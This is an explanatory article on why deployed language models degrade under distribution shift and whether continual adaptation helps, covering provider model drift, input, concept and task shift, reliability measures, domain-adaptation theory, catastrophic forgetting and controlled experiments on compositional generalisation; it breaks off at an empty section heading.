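# Why deployed language models fail when their tasks and inputs change, and whether continual adaptation helps

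## How a trained model meets a changing world

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It learns to do this from an enormous body of existing writing, and what it learns is stored in billions of numbers, called *weights*, which normally stay fixed once a company releases the model. People then use the model in a world that has changed since it was trained. They ask about a law that passed last month or paste in an error message from software that came out last week, and over time they find uses that nobody had in mind during training.

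A model's *deployment distribution* is the mix of requests, users, tools and surroundings it meets in use. *Distribution shift* is any difference between that mix and the data used to train and test the model. Deployed models normally face some shift. The questions are why models that score well across a wide range of tasks still fail under it, and whether models that keep learning after release do any better.

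### From training text to retirement

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes six stages in developing such a model. Developers first collect and clean text, much of it from the internet. In *pre-training*, they run this text through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and adjust the weights when a prediction is wrong. The result is a *base model* that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. Developers then *fine-tune* it by training it further on collected prompts with good answers and rewarding outputs that human raters prefer or that an automatic checker can confirm, as in mathematics or code. They alternate this training with tests until the model meets their specification.

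In the fourth stage, developers turn a model such as GPT-5 into a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and connections to other software. The next stage is release, often to other businesses, so one company's customer-service chatbot may run on another company's model. In the last stage, developers watch how the system performs, fine-tune it again, or connect it to databases of recent facts.

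A seventh stage, retirement, matters just as much to anyone who depends on the model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page sorts models into those that are active, those that are deprecated (still usable, but with a shutdown date) and those that no longer accept requests. OpenAI warns there that software built on its models may need occasional updates to keep working.

Each stage relies on material from a particular time. The pre-training text ends at some date, the fine-tuning prompts reflect what people wanted when they were collected, and the tests cover what the testers thought of at the time. Retraining from scratch on fresh text would solve part of this problem, but Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning of Large Language Models*, judged it prohibitively expensive. They also reported that models trained on such fixed collections gradually perform worse as time passes. Their survey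 covers models that are now old, and only newer measurements can show how far newer models decline in the same way.

### Where change enters

Suppose an online retailer builds a support assistant on a rented model. Its engineers write instructions, connect the assistant to the order database and policy documents, test it on last year's customer conversations and deploy it. After that, almost everything around the model's weights can change. New customers ask for different things, and the facts change. If the order database gets a new layout or a delivery firm renames a field in the data it sends, a call that used to work can return an error. Vinay (2025) notes in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* that engineers easily blame the model for such faults. The software that connects the assistant's parts can also be discontinued. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its developer tool Agent Builder for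 shutdown on 30 November 2026.

Of the changes that can affect a deployed model, a customer is most likely to overlook a change in the model itself, because its name may stay the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether commercial models favoured some founders when deciding how much to invest. He sent them the same startup pitch in September 2025 and again a year later, varying only the founder's name and university. By the second round, the providers had retired two of the original four models and withdrawn a third from the access route used in the study. The fourth, GPT-4.1, was still available under the same identifier and still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the average gap had shrunk from 16,950 to 12,966 euros. The requests were the same in both rounds, so a change in users cannot explain the difference.

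This result comes from one surviving model in a single-author preprint, and it measures a bias, not the rate of correct answers. A third run five weeks later found no further change in GPT-4.1. Still, the study usefully names two kinds of change that customers cannot easily tell apart. In *version drift*, the provider keeps the model but changes how it serves it, for instance through new safety filters or default settings. In *product drift*, the name comes to refer to a different model or to none. Google, for example, began serving Gemini 3.8 Flash under the Gemini 3.7 Flash identifier. Facchini also read the providers' policies and found notice periods of zero to six months. In both cases that could be checked, the provider gave less notice than its policy stated.

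### Input shift, concept shift and task shift

The changes on the retailer's side need to be divided further, because they cause different problems and need different repairs. If $x$ is a request and $y$ is the right answer to it, then $P(x)$ describes how often each request turns up, and $P(y|x)$ describes which answer is right for a given request.

Suppose first that the shop starts advertising to students, who write "where's my stuff" where older customers wrote "I would like to enquire about my order". The requests look different, but the right answers stay the same. This is *input shift*, in which $P(x)$ changes while $P(y|x)$ does not. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses the older technical name, covariate shift.

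Now the shop cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14. A customer writes, "I bought this three weeks ago, can I send it back?" The right answer is now no, though last month it was yes to the same question. This is *concept shift*, a change in $P(y|x)$. Being better at understanding customers' messages doesn't protect against it, because the messages don't contain the new refund window.

The third case is a new product line. The shop has always sold a few smart-home gadgets, but now it launches a whole range of them, and installation questions grow from a small share of the traffic to a large one. This is *task shift*, in which the share of each kind of task changes or a new kind appears. A change in the shares alone affects only $P(x)$, so it could also be classed as input shift, while Tamang and colleagues class wholly new categories as concept shift. Task shift has a separate name here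 because a change in the shares can severely worsen the overall results even when performance on each kind of task stays the same.

The boundaries also depend on how engineers build the system. If the assistant receives the current refund policy along with each question, then the input is the question plus the policy, and the right answer to any given pair stays the same when the policy changes. This turns a concept shift into an input shift, which a model that reads well can handle, but it works only while someone keeps the documents current. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and the technician accepts it and makes the wrong repair, although no component seems to have failed on its own.

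### What an average hides

Some invented numbers show how much damage task shift can do by itself. The assistant answers 95% of common requests correctly and 40% of installation questions, which make up 2% of traffic. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.98 \times 95\% + 0.02 \times 40\% = 93.9\%.$$

The new product range sells well and installation questions grow to 20% of traffic. Accuracy is now

$$0.80 \times 95\% + 0.20 \times 40\% = 84\%.$$

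The model has not changed, and it is as accurate on each kind of request as it was before. Yet wrong answers have risen from 61 to 160 per thousand conversations, including an increase from 12 to 120 on installation questions.

The retailer's test before release would barely have revealed this. A random sample of 1,000 old conversations contains about 20 installation questions. The assistant would get around eight of them right, but chance alone could make that four or twelve. If the engineers had checked these questions separately, they would have learned only that accuracy was somewhere between 20% and 60%. They probably would not have checked, because overall accuracy was almost 94%.

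The average also misleads people who are trying to improve the assistant. Suppose the engineers can either raise accuracy on common requests from 95% to 97% or double it on installation questions from 40% to 80%, but not both.

| Assistant | Accuracy with 2% installation questions | Accuracy with 20% installation questions |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 93.9% | 84.0% |
| Better on common requests (97%) | 95.9% | 85.6% |
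| Better on installation questions (80%) | 94.7% | 92.0% |

Judged on last year's conversations, the first repair wins. After the shift it is worse by more than six points.

The same thing happens with whole models. When people say that a model generalises across tasks, they usually mean that its average performance over a broad collection of tasks is high. A model can have a high average and still do very poorly on one kind of task, if the collection contains little of it. Training has the same limitation, since it minimises average error over the training data, and the usual guarantee that this carries over to new data assumes that the new data come from the same distribution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current capabilities as "jagged", excellent on some hard problems and poor on some basic ones, and identifies an "evaluation gap" between results before release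 and performance in real use. A change in the mix of tasks is only one cause of that gap. The report also attributes it to outdated or narrow tests and to test questions that had leaked into the training data.

### Reliability and brittleness

*Reliability* means how consistently and predictably a system succeeds, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. Engineers define it under specific conditions. Pan and colleagues call a system reliable only over a stated period and under stated operating conditions, and they consider the evidence out of date once the model, its document collection or its tools change significantly. On this view, "the assistant is 94% accurate" is incomplete without the requests and the period it covers.

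Even with the requests held fixed, an average can describe very different systems. Imagine two assistants that both succeed 80% of the time. One always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest; the other has an 80% chance on every task, every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score this kind of consistency by taking the success rate $p$ on each task over repeated runs and averaging $(2p-1)^2$. The first assistant gets 1 and the second 0.36. The second has only a 33% chance of getting the same task right five times in a row. A manager could work with the first assistant by sending the hopeless fifth of the tasks to human staff. With the second there is nothing to sort by, unless it can signal which of its own answers are doubtful. (A perfect consistency score is no proof of competence, though. The first assistant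 earns part of it by failing every time.)

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two collections, one of general assistant work and one of simulated airline customer service. Accuracy rose a good deal over those two years. A combined reliability score, which covers consistency, resistance to disturbances and how well confidence matches success, rose moderately on customer service and barely at all on the general tasks. It is uncertain how far reliability lags behind accuracy, because the customer-service set had only 26 usable tasks after they removed faulty ones and the score depends on which components are included. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant to a person who checks its work but unacceptable when it works alone.

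*Brittleness* is a narrower term for a large loss of performance from a change that a competent person would barely notice or would easily handle. An assistant that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan" is brittle, and so is one that breaks when a database returns the same columns in a different order. The retailer's fall from 93.9% to 84% does not indicate brittleness, because the assistant was bad at installation questions from the start and the shift brought more of them. In both cases, an observer would see what looks like a good model that has suddenly got worse.

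### Three channels for continued learning

*Continual adaptation* is any change to a system that comes from its experience after deployment. That experience can enter the system through three channels. In the *context* channel, the system puts examples or past attempts in the prompt, and the model uses them without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In the *memory* channel, the system stores notes or past cases outside the model and fetches them in later sessions. In the *weights* channel, developers train the model further on new data, which changes its parameters and risks *forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities.

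For the support assistant, these might be a transcript of a well-handled installation call in the prompt, a growing file of solved cases, or a fine-tuning run on the past month's conversations. The retailer has less control over fine-tuning, because the model's provider can withdraw it. OpenAI, for example, is phasing out new fine-tuning jobs on its platform, and its active existing customers lose the option on 6 January 2027. Adapted systems may also need retesting. Pan and colleagues would treat every change that a system makes to itself and keeps as a repair with its own version number, which engineers must test again because the earlier results come from the old configuration.

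### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A mathematical result about learning can show what must happen if certain assumptions hold, such as how much extra error follows when future data differ from past data by a given amount. Researchers must check empirically whether a particular product satisfies those assumptions. Training experiments give more direct evidence about causes. If researchers train the same model on two collections of data, such as user prompts from different periods, they can attribute the difference in results to the data. These experiments tend to be small because training is expensive.

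Researchers can compare a trained model's results on material from before and after its training cutoff. This measures decay over calendar time, but newer questions may also happen to be harder. Tests that change a task's wording, numbers or context avoid this problem because the task itself stays the same. They are the most direct way to find brittleness, but they don't measure how often such changes occur in real use. Reports from deployed systems prove that a failure occurs in practice, but they can't provide a failure rate without a count of how many times people used the system. Surveys of researchers record what informed people expect, which is useful mainly where nobody has measured anything yet.

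To find out whether adaptation helps, an experimenter has to run the same system twice on the same sequence of tasks, once with its accumulated experience and once without. The difference in performance is the *gain* from experience, measured only for those tasks in that order. A system that gains on new tasks may still have become worse at old ones, so the experimenter has to retest the old tasks to find out.

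## What theory says about learning from the past

The retailer's engineers would like a guarantee that an assistant that made few errors on last year's conversations will also make few next year. Learning theory offers such guarantees, but each depends on how the two years' conversations differ. Most of the proofs concern learners much simpler than a language model. Such a learner picks one rule from a limited set to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message is a complaint. The proofs still show where the errors after a shift come from and which of them more old data could remove.

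### A ceiling on the error after a shift

Suppose a learner has chosen a rule using old data and now applies it to new data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that

$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{error on old data} + \text{distance} + \text{shared error}.$$

The distance compares the old and new inputs without using the right answers. Any two candidate rules disagree at some rate on the old messages and at some rate on the new ones, and the distance is the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs of rules. The shared error is the lowest sum of error rates in the two periods that any single candidate rule achieves.

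The proof compares the learner's rule with the best shared rule. On the new data, the learner's rule can be wrong only where the best shared rule is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is higher on the new data than on the old data by at most the distance. On the old data, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these bounds gives the three terms.

If a complaint filter has an error of 5% on old messages, the distance is 10 percentage points and the shared error is 3%, then its error on new messages is at most 18%. The actual error could be much lower, for example 4%.

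Concept shift shows up in the shared error. After the retailer shortened its refund window, for example, purchases made three weeks ago could no longer be returned. If messages about such purchases make up 10% of requests both before and after the change, any fixed rule that decides from the message alone gets them wrong in one period or the other, so the shared error is at least 10%. The distance can still be zero, because customers write the same messages as before.

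Engineers can estimate the distance without knowing any right answers by training a classifier to tell old messages from new ones. The better the classifier does, the further apart the two sets are. The shared error is harder to estimate because that takes plenty of new examples with correct answers, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone who had those would not need to adapt an old rule. Engineers therefore usually have to assume that the shared error is small, even though it is the term that a changed refund policy increases.

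One test of the theory used simple word-counting classifiers to sort Amazon reviews into positive and negative. The classifiers were trained on reviews of other products, such as books and DVDs, and tested on reviews of clothing. Training on more distant products led to more errors on clothing, as the theory predicts. But the estimated distance from books or DVDs alone put the theory's upper bound on the error rate well above one half, which is the error rate of a coin toss. The bound therefore matched the trend in errors but was too loose to be a useful estimate.

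In the same theory, the formula for mixing old and new examples gives the old ones no weight once the learner has more than about $d/A^2$ new examples with correct answers. Here $d$ measures how flexible the set of candidate rules is, and $A$ combines the distance with the shared error. With values close to those of the review data, this threshold is about 3,130 clothing reviews. Beyond it, even an unlimited supply of book reviews would make the results worse, because adding more old data doesn't reduce the bias they introduce.

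Language models fit these assumptions badly because they choose among many thousands of possible next fragments, and often several would be acceptable. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) argues that the 2010 bounds are practical only where each input has one definite answer, and that their distances are hard to estimate because they require a search for the worst case. Where even a perfect predictor must sometimes be wrong, the shared error includes the unavoidable errors from both periods, which raises the bound.

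Researchers have used the bound as a guide anyway. *UDALM* (2021), on adapting a language model to a new domain, gives it as background theory and describes methods that shrink the distance by training a model to represent old and new texts similarly. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that a smaller distance can be insufficient when no single rule has low error on both old and new data. For example, if a model represented refund questions from before and after the policy change identically, the distance would be zero, but the model would still get the answers wrong.

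### When the old data contain no similar cases

If the mix of requests has changed, developers can *reweight* the old data to resemble the new. For example, if students wrote 5% of last year's messages but write 50% of this year's, training can give each old student message ten times its original weight and every other message about half. This works well for input shift as long as last year's data contain enough student messages. With only a handful, each one counts for so much that an odd message can distort the result. If no student wrote to the shop last year, there are no student messages to reweight.

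*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that no method can be relied on to work without similar past cases unless it makes further assumptions. The learner in the proof receives old cases with the right answers and new cases without them. Two possible worlds could share all of this data, yet the right answer to every new case could be yes in one and no in the other. None of the new cases occurred in the old data, so both worlds fit the old answers, and both count as pure input shift. Because the learner has the same information in both worlds, it has to choose in the same way. Every new case it gets right in one world, it gets wrong in the other, so its error is 50% or more in at least one of them.

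They also showed that reweighting can make predictions much worse. Suppose the cases lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the learner can use only rules that answer yes below some cut-off and no above it. The old cases are spread evenly along the line, and the new cases all lie beyond 0.9. The right answer is yes up to 0.7, no from 0.7 to 0.9, and yes again beyond 0.9. The best cut-off for the old data is 0.7, which is wrong on every new case. Reweighting the old data to favour cases beyond 0.9 moves the cut-off to 1 and makes every new answer right. But if the right answer beyond 0.9 has since changed to no, the old cut-off was already right on every new case, and reweighting makes it wrong on all of them. The learner can't tell these two situations apart from new cases without answers.

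Under input shift, the right answer to each request stays the same. This is a weak assumption for language, because customers seldom send exactly the same message twice, and almost any pattern of answers to new messages is compatible with it. Learning becomes possible with the further assumption that similar requests have similar answers, for some workable notion of "similar". Tamang and colleagues classify repair methods partly on this basis. What they call domain adaptation assumes that new inputs overlap with old ones, whereas domain generalisation has to work without access to the new inputs.

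Pre-training probably supplies a language model with much of the similarity it needs. "Where's my stuff" and "I would like to enquire about my order" appear in similar contexts in the pre-training text, so a model can treat them alike even if a shop has only received one of them. Pre-training can't supply facts that did not exist when the text was written, and reweighting text from 2024 won't reveal the provisions of a law passed in 2026.

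### How far back to look

The discussion so far has assumed only two periods, old and new. Deployed systems more often face gradual change, so their developers have to decide how much past data to train on.

Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, asked how long a learner can go between observations of a changing world without losing track of it. In their model, the kinds of question stay the same while the right answers slowly change. The learner looks only at the most recent examples and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them.

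The choice of how many examples to use comes down to two opposing errors. With few examples, the learner is at the mercy of chance, and this sampling error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. With many examples, the oldest describe a world that has gone, and under steady drift this error grows in proportion to $n$. The extra error, compared with the best rule for today, is then at most

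$$E(n) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{n}} + bn,$$

where $a$ reflects how hard the task is to learn and $b$ how fast the world drifts. To find the best $n$, set the slope to zero:

$$-\frac{a}{2n^{3/2}} + b = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \left(\frac{a}{2b}\right)^{2/3}.$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.0001$, the best window is about 292 examples and the extra error is about 0.088. If the world drifts ten times as fast, the best window shrinks to about 63 examples and the extra error rises to 0.19.

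| Most recent examples used | Extra error, slow drift ($b = 0.0001$) | Extra error, fast drift ($b = 0.001$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.317 | 0.326 |
| 63 | 0.132 | 0.189 |
| 292 | 0.088 | 0.351 |
| 1,000 | 0.132 | above 1 (no guarantee) |

Neither the whole history nor the newest data alone is best to learn from. Misjudging the drift also hurts performance. When the data changes quickly, a learner that keeps 292 examples does worse than one that keeps ten.

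The formula also implies that a busy system should discard old data sooner than a quiet one. The drift $b$ is measured per example, so if the shop's traffic doubles while the world changes at the same pace, $b$ halves. The best window then holds about 59% more examples but covers about 21% less time.

With the best $n$, the extra error is proportional to the cube root of $b$, so halving it requires drift eight times slower. Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, let the examples themselves drift and gave necessary and sufficient conditions on the speed of change for some learner to succeed. *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* then established that no algorithm can improve on the cube-root relation by more than a logarithmic factor. Learners can tolerate faster drift when some candidate rule is always exactly right and the labels contain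 no mistakes. In this setting, Helmbold and Long found that for two simple families of rules, the tolerable drift shrinks with the square of the target error, so halving the error requires drift only about four times slower.

Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, derived a bound of the same form as $a/\sqrt{n} + bn$ using a better measure of drift. Earlier work had counted every difference between today's data and yesterday's, including those irrelevant to the task. The new measure is the most that any candidate rule's error could change from one day to the next. They also stress that we should not expect the error to go to zero as the sample grows. In ordinary statistics it does, so collecting more data is usually safe advice.

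The results above assume a known speed of drift, but in practice it is unknown. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, removed that assumption. Their method starts with a window containing only the newest example and compares it with a window twice as long. If no candidate rule's performance differs between the two by more than chance would produce, the method adopts the longer window and repeats the comparison. Otherwise it stops. They proved that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best bound achievable with knowledge of the drift. Their proof requires independent examples, and they show how to do the comparison only for yes-or-no classification and linear regression. Hanneke and Yang had already relaxed the independence requirement in 2019, as *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*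 (2024) notes, but they assumed a known limit on the drift.

Language departs from the formula in a more basic way, because a language model learns many things that drift at different speeds. Arithmetic doesn't drift, so its $b$ is zero and the best window is everything ever written. Grammar drifts slowly and prices drift quickly, so a single window would be too short for grammar or too long for prices. This is a reason to train a model on a long history and supply current prices through a database. Change is also often sudden, like the new refund window, or seasonal. Last December's conversations may be a better guide to this December than October's are, but a window chosen with the formula would drop the December conversations first because they are older.

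### How new learning can erase the old

A learner that picks a window trains from scratch on the examples it keeps. When a deployed language model receives further training, it starts from weights that already hold what it learned before, and the new training can overwrite them. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier learning *catastrophic forgetting*.

A model with a single weight, $\theta$, shows how this happens. Its error on the old task is $\theta^2/2$, which is zero at $\theta = 0$, and its error on the new task is $(\theta-1)^2/2$, which is zero at $\theta = 1$. After learning the old task, the weight is at 0. Training on the new task alone then moves it to 1, because the new data contain no information about the old task, and the old error rises from 0 to 0.5. Training on both tasks together would have settled at $\theta = 0.5$, with an error of 0.125 on each.

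One remedy, *replay*, mixes old examples into the new training. If they make up 10% of the mix, the weight ends at 0.9. The old error falls from 0.5 to 0.405, and the new error rises only from 0 to 0.005. At 50%, the result is the same as joint training. Another remedy penalises the weight for moving away from its old value. With a penalty of $c\theta^2/2$, the weight ends at $1/(1+c)$, so $c = 1$ gives the same result as 50% replay, and a very large $c$ prevents the model from learning anything new. Shi and colleagues describe a version for large models that penalises changes to each weight according to how much the old tasks depend on it.

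In a model with one weight, every improvement on the old task worsens performance on the new one. This is the *stability–plasticity trade-off* between keeping old abilities (stability) and acquiring new ones (plasticity). Replay and penalties only change where the model falls on this trade-off.

Larger models can avoid forgetting because many different settings of their weights may solve the same task. Suppose the model has a second weight, the old task still needs $\theta_1 = 0$, and the new task needs $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 1$. The setting $\theta_1 = 0$, $\theta_2 = 1$ solves both perfectly, and joint training finds it. If we instead train on the new task alone, starting from zero, ordinary gradient descent changes both weights equally and ends at 0.5 and 0.5, which leaves an error of 0.125 on the old task. With ten weights sharing the new task in this way, each moves by only 0.1 and the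 old error is 0.005. In this example, size therefore makes forgetting avoidable, and also reduces it when training does nothing to prevent it.

Real networks are far less tidy than this example, and only experiments can show how much language models forget in practice. Making a model larger does not help if the old and new tasks require opposite answers to the same input, as the refund question does unless the prompt includes the date or the policy. The example also leaves out backward transfer, Shi and colleagues' term for when learning a new task improves performance on an old one.

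Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning Has Perfect Memory and Is NP-Hard*, showed that a learner generally needs a perfect memory of the past to guarantee that it never forgets. It has to keep track of every setting of the weights that still solves all the earlier tasks, because the next task may rule out almost any of them. In the two-weight example, the learner can do this by remembering that $\theta_1$ must stay at zero, but most cases have no such shortcut. They also showed that finding a suitable setting is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. These results apply to guaranteed, optimal learning in the worst case. A model that stores a small sample of old examples may still do well on the tasks it actually meets, and they thought their theorem helped explain why replay has worked well.

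### Whether a better score on familiar data carries over

The retailer cannot use any of these results to decide which of two models to rent. The adaptation bound gives only an upper limit on each model's error, so the model with the lower limit may still have the higher error.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many image-recognition models, each tested on data like its training data and on shifted data, such as photographs from other wildlife cameras. On most of the datasets, the two accuracies lay close to a line when plotted against each other, a regularity that the theory doesn't predict. Models that were more accurate on familiar images were also more accurate on shifted ones, across different designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. All of the models could lose accuracy on the shifted data, but their ranking stayed mostly the same. The relation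 was much weaker on some datasets, including one of tissue images from different hospitals.

Teney and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where the models that did best on familiar data did worse on shifted data. They argued that earlier studies could miss such cases because of which models those studies chose to compare.

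Both patterns can arise from the same data. Suppose a classifier can use either a dependable clue that is right 85% of the time on all data, or a shortcut that is right 95% of the time on familiar data and 50% after the shift. Tamang and colleagues describe a similar shortcut, in which the training pictures show dogs on grass and a later picture shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. A model that always uses the dependable clue scores 85% before and after the shift. One that uses the shortcut half the time scores 90% and then 67.5%, and one that always uses it scores 95% and then 50%. Among these models, a higher familiar score predicts a lower shifted one. But if all the models used the dependable clue, some more skilfully than others, a higher familiar score would predict a higher shifted one, as Miller and colleagues found.

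When choosing a model, it therefore matters why one scored better. A model that leads on last year's conversations because it is newer and more capable in general will probably keep its lead on new ones. But if the candidates are variants of one model, fine-tuned ever more closely on those conversations, the lead may come from quirks of last year's customers. This is an inference from the theory and from simpler classifiers. It is difficult to test on commercial language models because outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on, so they can't say with confidence which test questions resemble its training data.

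### Measuring the distance between two bodies of text

Most of these results need a measure of how far the new data are from the old, and nobody has a satisfactory one for text. If the measure counts every difference, two collections with different spelling conventions are far apart, even though spelling hardly affects any answer. Mohri and Muñoz Medina note that such a distance also can't be estimated accurately from samples. A measure that counts only the differences the candidate rules can detect avoids this problem when the learner is simple. But a large language model can detect so much that one mention of a recent event may be enough to separate this year's text from last year's. The distance is then close to its maximum, and the bound guarantees nothing.

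Simpler statistics are easy to compute, but it isn't clear which of them matter. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tracked several in three large collections of web text. Over time, the documents became longer and easier to compress, and their topics, mix of parts of speech and a numerical summary of their meaning drifted from their starting points. These statistics could miss a small but important change, since two sets of shop documents could match on all of them and differ only in whether the refund window is 30 days or 14.

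The same study found that training on past text and testing on future text reduces performance more than the reverse. The adaptation bound doesn't account for this asymmetry. Its distance and shared error are the same in both directions, so only the error on the training period can differ. One plausible reason for the asymmetry is that people can write about past events but not future ones. A useful distance for language would have to account for the order in which people wrote the texts.

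## Experiments that control the training data

Outsiders seldom know a commercial model's training data, so they can't tell how many of its failures come from inputs that were new to it. Suppose the retailer tests its assistant on a gadget that came out last month. The assistant may answer correctly because the model copes well with new products, or because the manufacturer put the manual online early enough for the training text to include it. If it answers incorrectly, the question may have been new to the model or just hard.

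Experimenters get around this by choosing the training data themselves. Some invent a tiny artificial language and train a model on nothing else. Others take an existing model, whose pre-training text remains unknown, and fine-tune copies of it on different collections of real prompts. The copies share everything except the fine-tuning data. (Pre-training separate models on text from single years is a third option, and mainly useful for studying how models age.)

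### An artificial alphabet

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) studies *chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Its tasks use the 26 letters of the alphabet and two operations. *Rotate* replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. *Shift* moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. A typical task applies two operations in a row, and the model must write the intermediate string and then the answer. For "rotate, then shift", APPL gives NCCY and then CCYN.

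They trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights only on such strings. Their standard model got both the step and the answer right every time on the kinds of task it was trained on. They then trained a model on three of the four possible pairs of operations and tested it on the fourth. Both operations had appeared in its training data, but not in that combination, and it got 0.01% of the cases right.

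The intermediate steps show what went wrong. One model had been trained only on "rotate, then shift". Asked to rotate HUSP twice, it wrote UHFC, then shifted instead of rotating again, which gave HFCU rather than HUSP. The model had continued the pattern from its training and ignored the second instruction. Its first step was correct only because both tasks begin with a rotation.

The reverse also happened when a model trained on "rotate, then shift" had to shift first and then rotate. All of its intermediate steps were wrong, but all of its answers were right, because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. Someone who checked only the answers would have concluded that the model could follow the new order. Zhao, Tan and colleagues then added a third operation, which reverses the string. Order does matter when combining shifting and reversing, and a model trained on one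 order of that pair got every step and every answer wrong on the other.

Changing the length reduced accuracy just as much. A model trained on four-letter strings got every three-letter and five-letter string wrong. For example, it gave a four-letter answer for the five-letter string IGLLQ. Models trained on two-step tasks failed on one-step tasks. The team also changed the format by inserting, deleting or replacing symbols at random, and accuracy fell steadily as they changed more symbols. These format results are harder to interpret because some of the changes also alter the task. Deleting one of the two operations, for example, turns a two-step task into a one-step task, which the models already couldn't do.

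Zhao, Tan and colleagues repaired the failures by training a model further. The model quickly learned the missing task, even though only about 0.015% of the data in this further training came from that task. They call this a patch because the next missing task will need one too. A patch would still be worthwhile for a company with a deployed model, provided that someone knows which task is missing.

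They also prove an upper limit on the error after a shift, similar to the one by Ben-David and colleagues. When the test task never occurs in training, this limit is above 100%, so it is consistent with perfect answers as well as with the failures.

### Whether small models tell us about large ones

Because a model with 62,000 weights may not behave like one with hundreds of billions, Zhao, Tan and colleagues repeated the experiments with models of different sizes. The larger models did better on tasks close to their training data but failed in the same way on more distant ones. The researchers also fine-tuned two existing language models, LLaMA3-8B (8 billion weights) and Qwen3-14B (14 billion). Both had answered at random before fine-tuning, which suggests that the artificial tasks were new to them. Afterwards, both scored 100% on the tasks they had been trained on. On a new combination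 of familiar operations, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.5% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%. When the number of steps changed, neither scored above 0.3%.

These experiments test the effect of model size better than the effect of variety in the training data. A model that has only seen "rotate, then shift" can ignore the instruction without predicting any worse, because the instruction never varies. A commercial model learns from a huge range of differently worded tasks, and in most of them ignoring the instruction would lead to a wrong prediction. The two ready-made models had such variety in their pre-training, but they were then trained on one narrow kind of puzzle for 24,000 rounds of 128 examples each, which may have overwritten some of their ability to follow instructions. This is an inference from the set-up, and the team did not test it. A more telling test for a commercial model would explain the two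 operations in the prompt, without any fine-tuning, and ask for a new combination.

The experiments show that a model can score perfectly on practised tasks and still fail completely when the same parts are recombined. They also give a reason not to accept written reasoning as proof that a model followed a method, since the models sometimes wrote correct steps with a wrong answer, or wrong steps with a correct answer. The experiments can't show how often commercial models fail this way, because they used models trained on 26 letters.

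### Learning to add from the left

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such failures in the training process. They trained models of about 10 million weights on arithmetic and recorded when the models learned each part of a task. One task was to add four numbers of up to three digits. People start with the units because each column may carry into the one to its left. The models learned the thousands digit of the answer first, then the hundreds, tens and units, even when the training data gave the answers with the units first.

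The likely reason is that some digits of the answer are easier to guess than others. If one of the four numbers starts with a 9, the total is more likely to exceed 1,000, so a single input digit helps predict the first digit of the answer. Knowing that one number ends in 7 doesn't help predict the last digit, because the other three numbers make every final digit equally likely. The 7 helps only when combined with information about the carry. For example, if the units column carries nothing, a 7 in it means that the answer ends in 7, 8 or 9.

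The team expressed this with *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero between a single input digit and any of the answer's last three digits, but becomes positive once the carry out of that column is known. They therefore suggest that a model first learns the thousands digit from the direct clue, which also teaches it about carries, and can then start learning the lower digits.

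To test this, they replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. Models that wrote their answers backwards then failed to learn any of the lower digits, getting each one wrong about 90% of the time, the same as random guessing. The same happened when the answers were correct but errors in the thousands digit didn't count during training. But when answers were in the normal order and the hundreds digit was random, the model still learned the tens and units, though about five times more slowly.

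Learning in an odd order is not a fault if the model ends up adding correctly, but in sorting the team found lasting damage. Their model, trained to put four numbers in order, learned to compare the different digit positions all at once. Its error rate was 1.7% on lists like those in its training data. They then gave it lists such as 1000, 6589, 6682, 9999, where the second digits of the middle two numbers put 6589 first but the last digits would put it second. In 6.6% of such cases the model mixed up the digits of the two numbers, for instance by writing 6582 and 6689. When both digits pointed to the same order, it did so in 3.6% of cases. A person who can sort numbers would hardly ever make this mistake, so it is a clear but mild example of brittleness.

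Larger models, with up to 100 million weights, also learned to add from the left, as did a ready-made model with a billion weights. Writing out the sum of each column reduced the training a model needed to learn addition from about 60,000 steps to about 1,000, but the model still learned the thousands digit first.

### Ten language models and longer word problems

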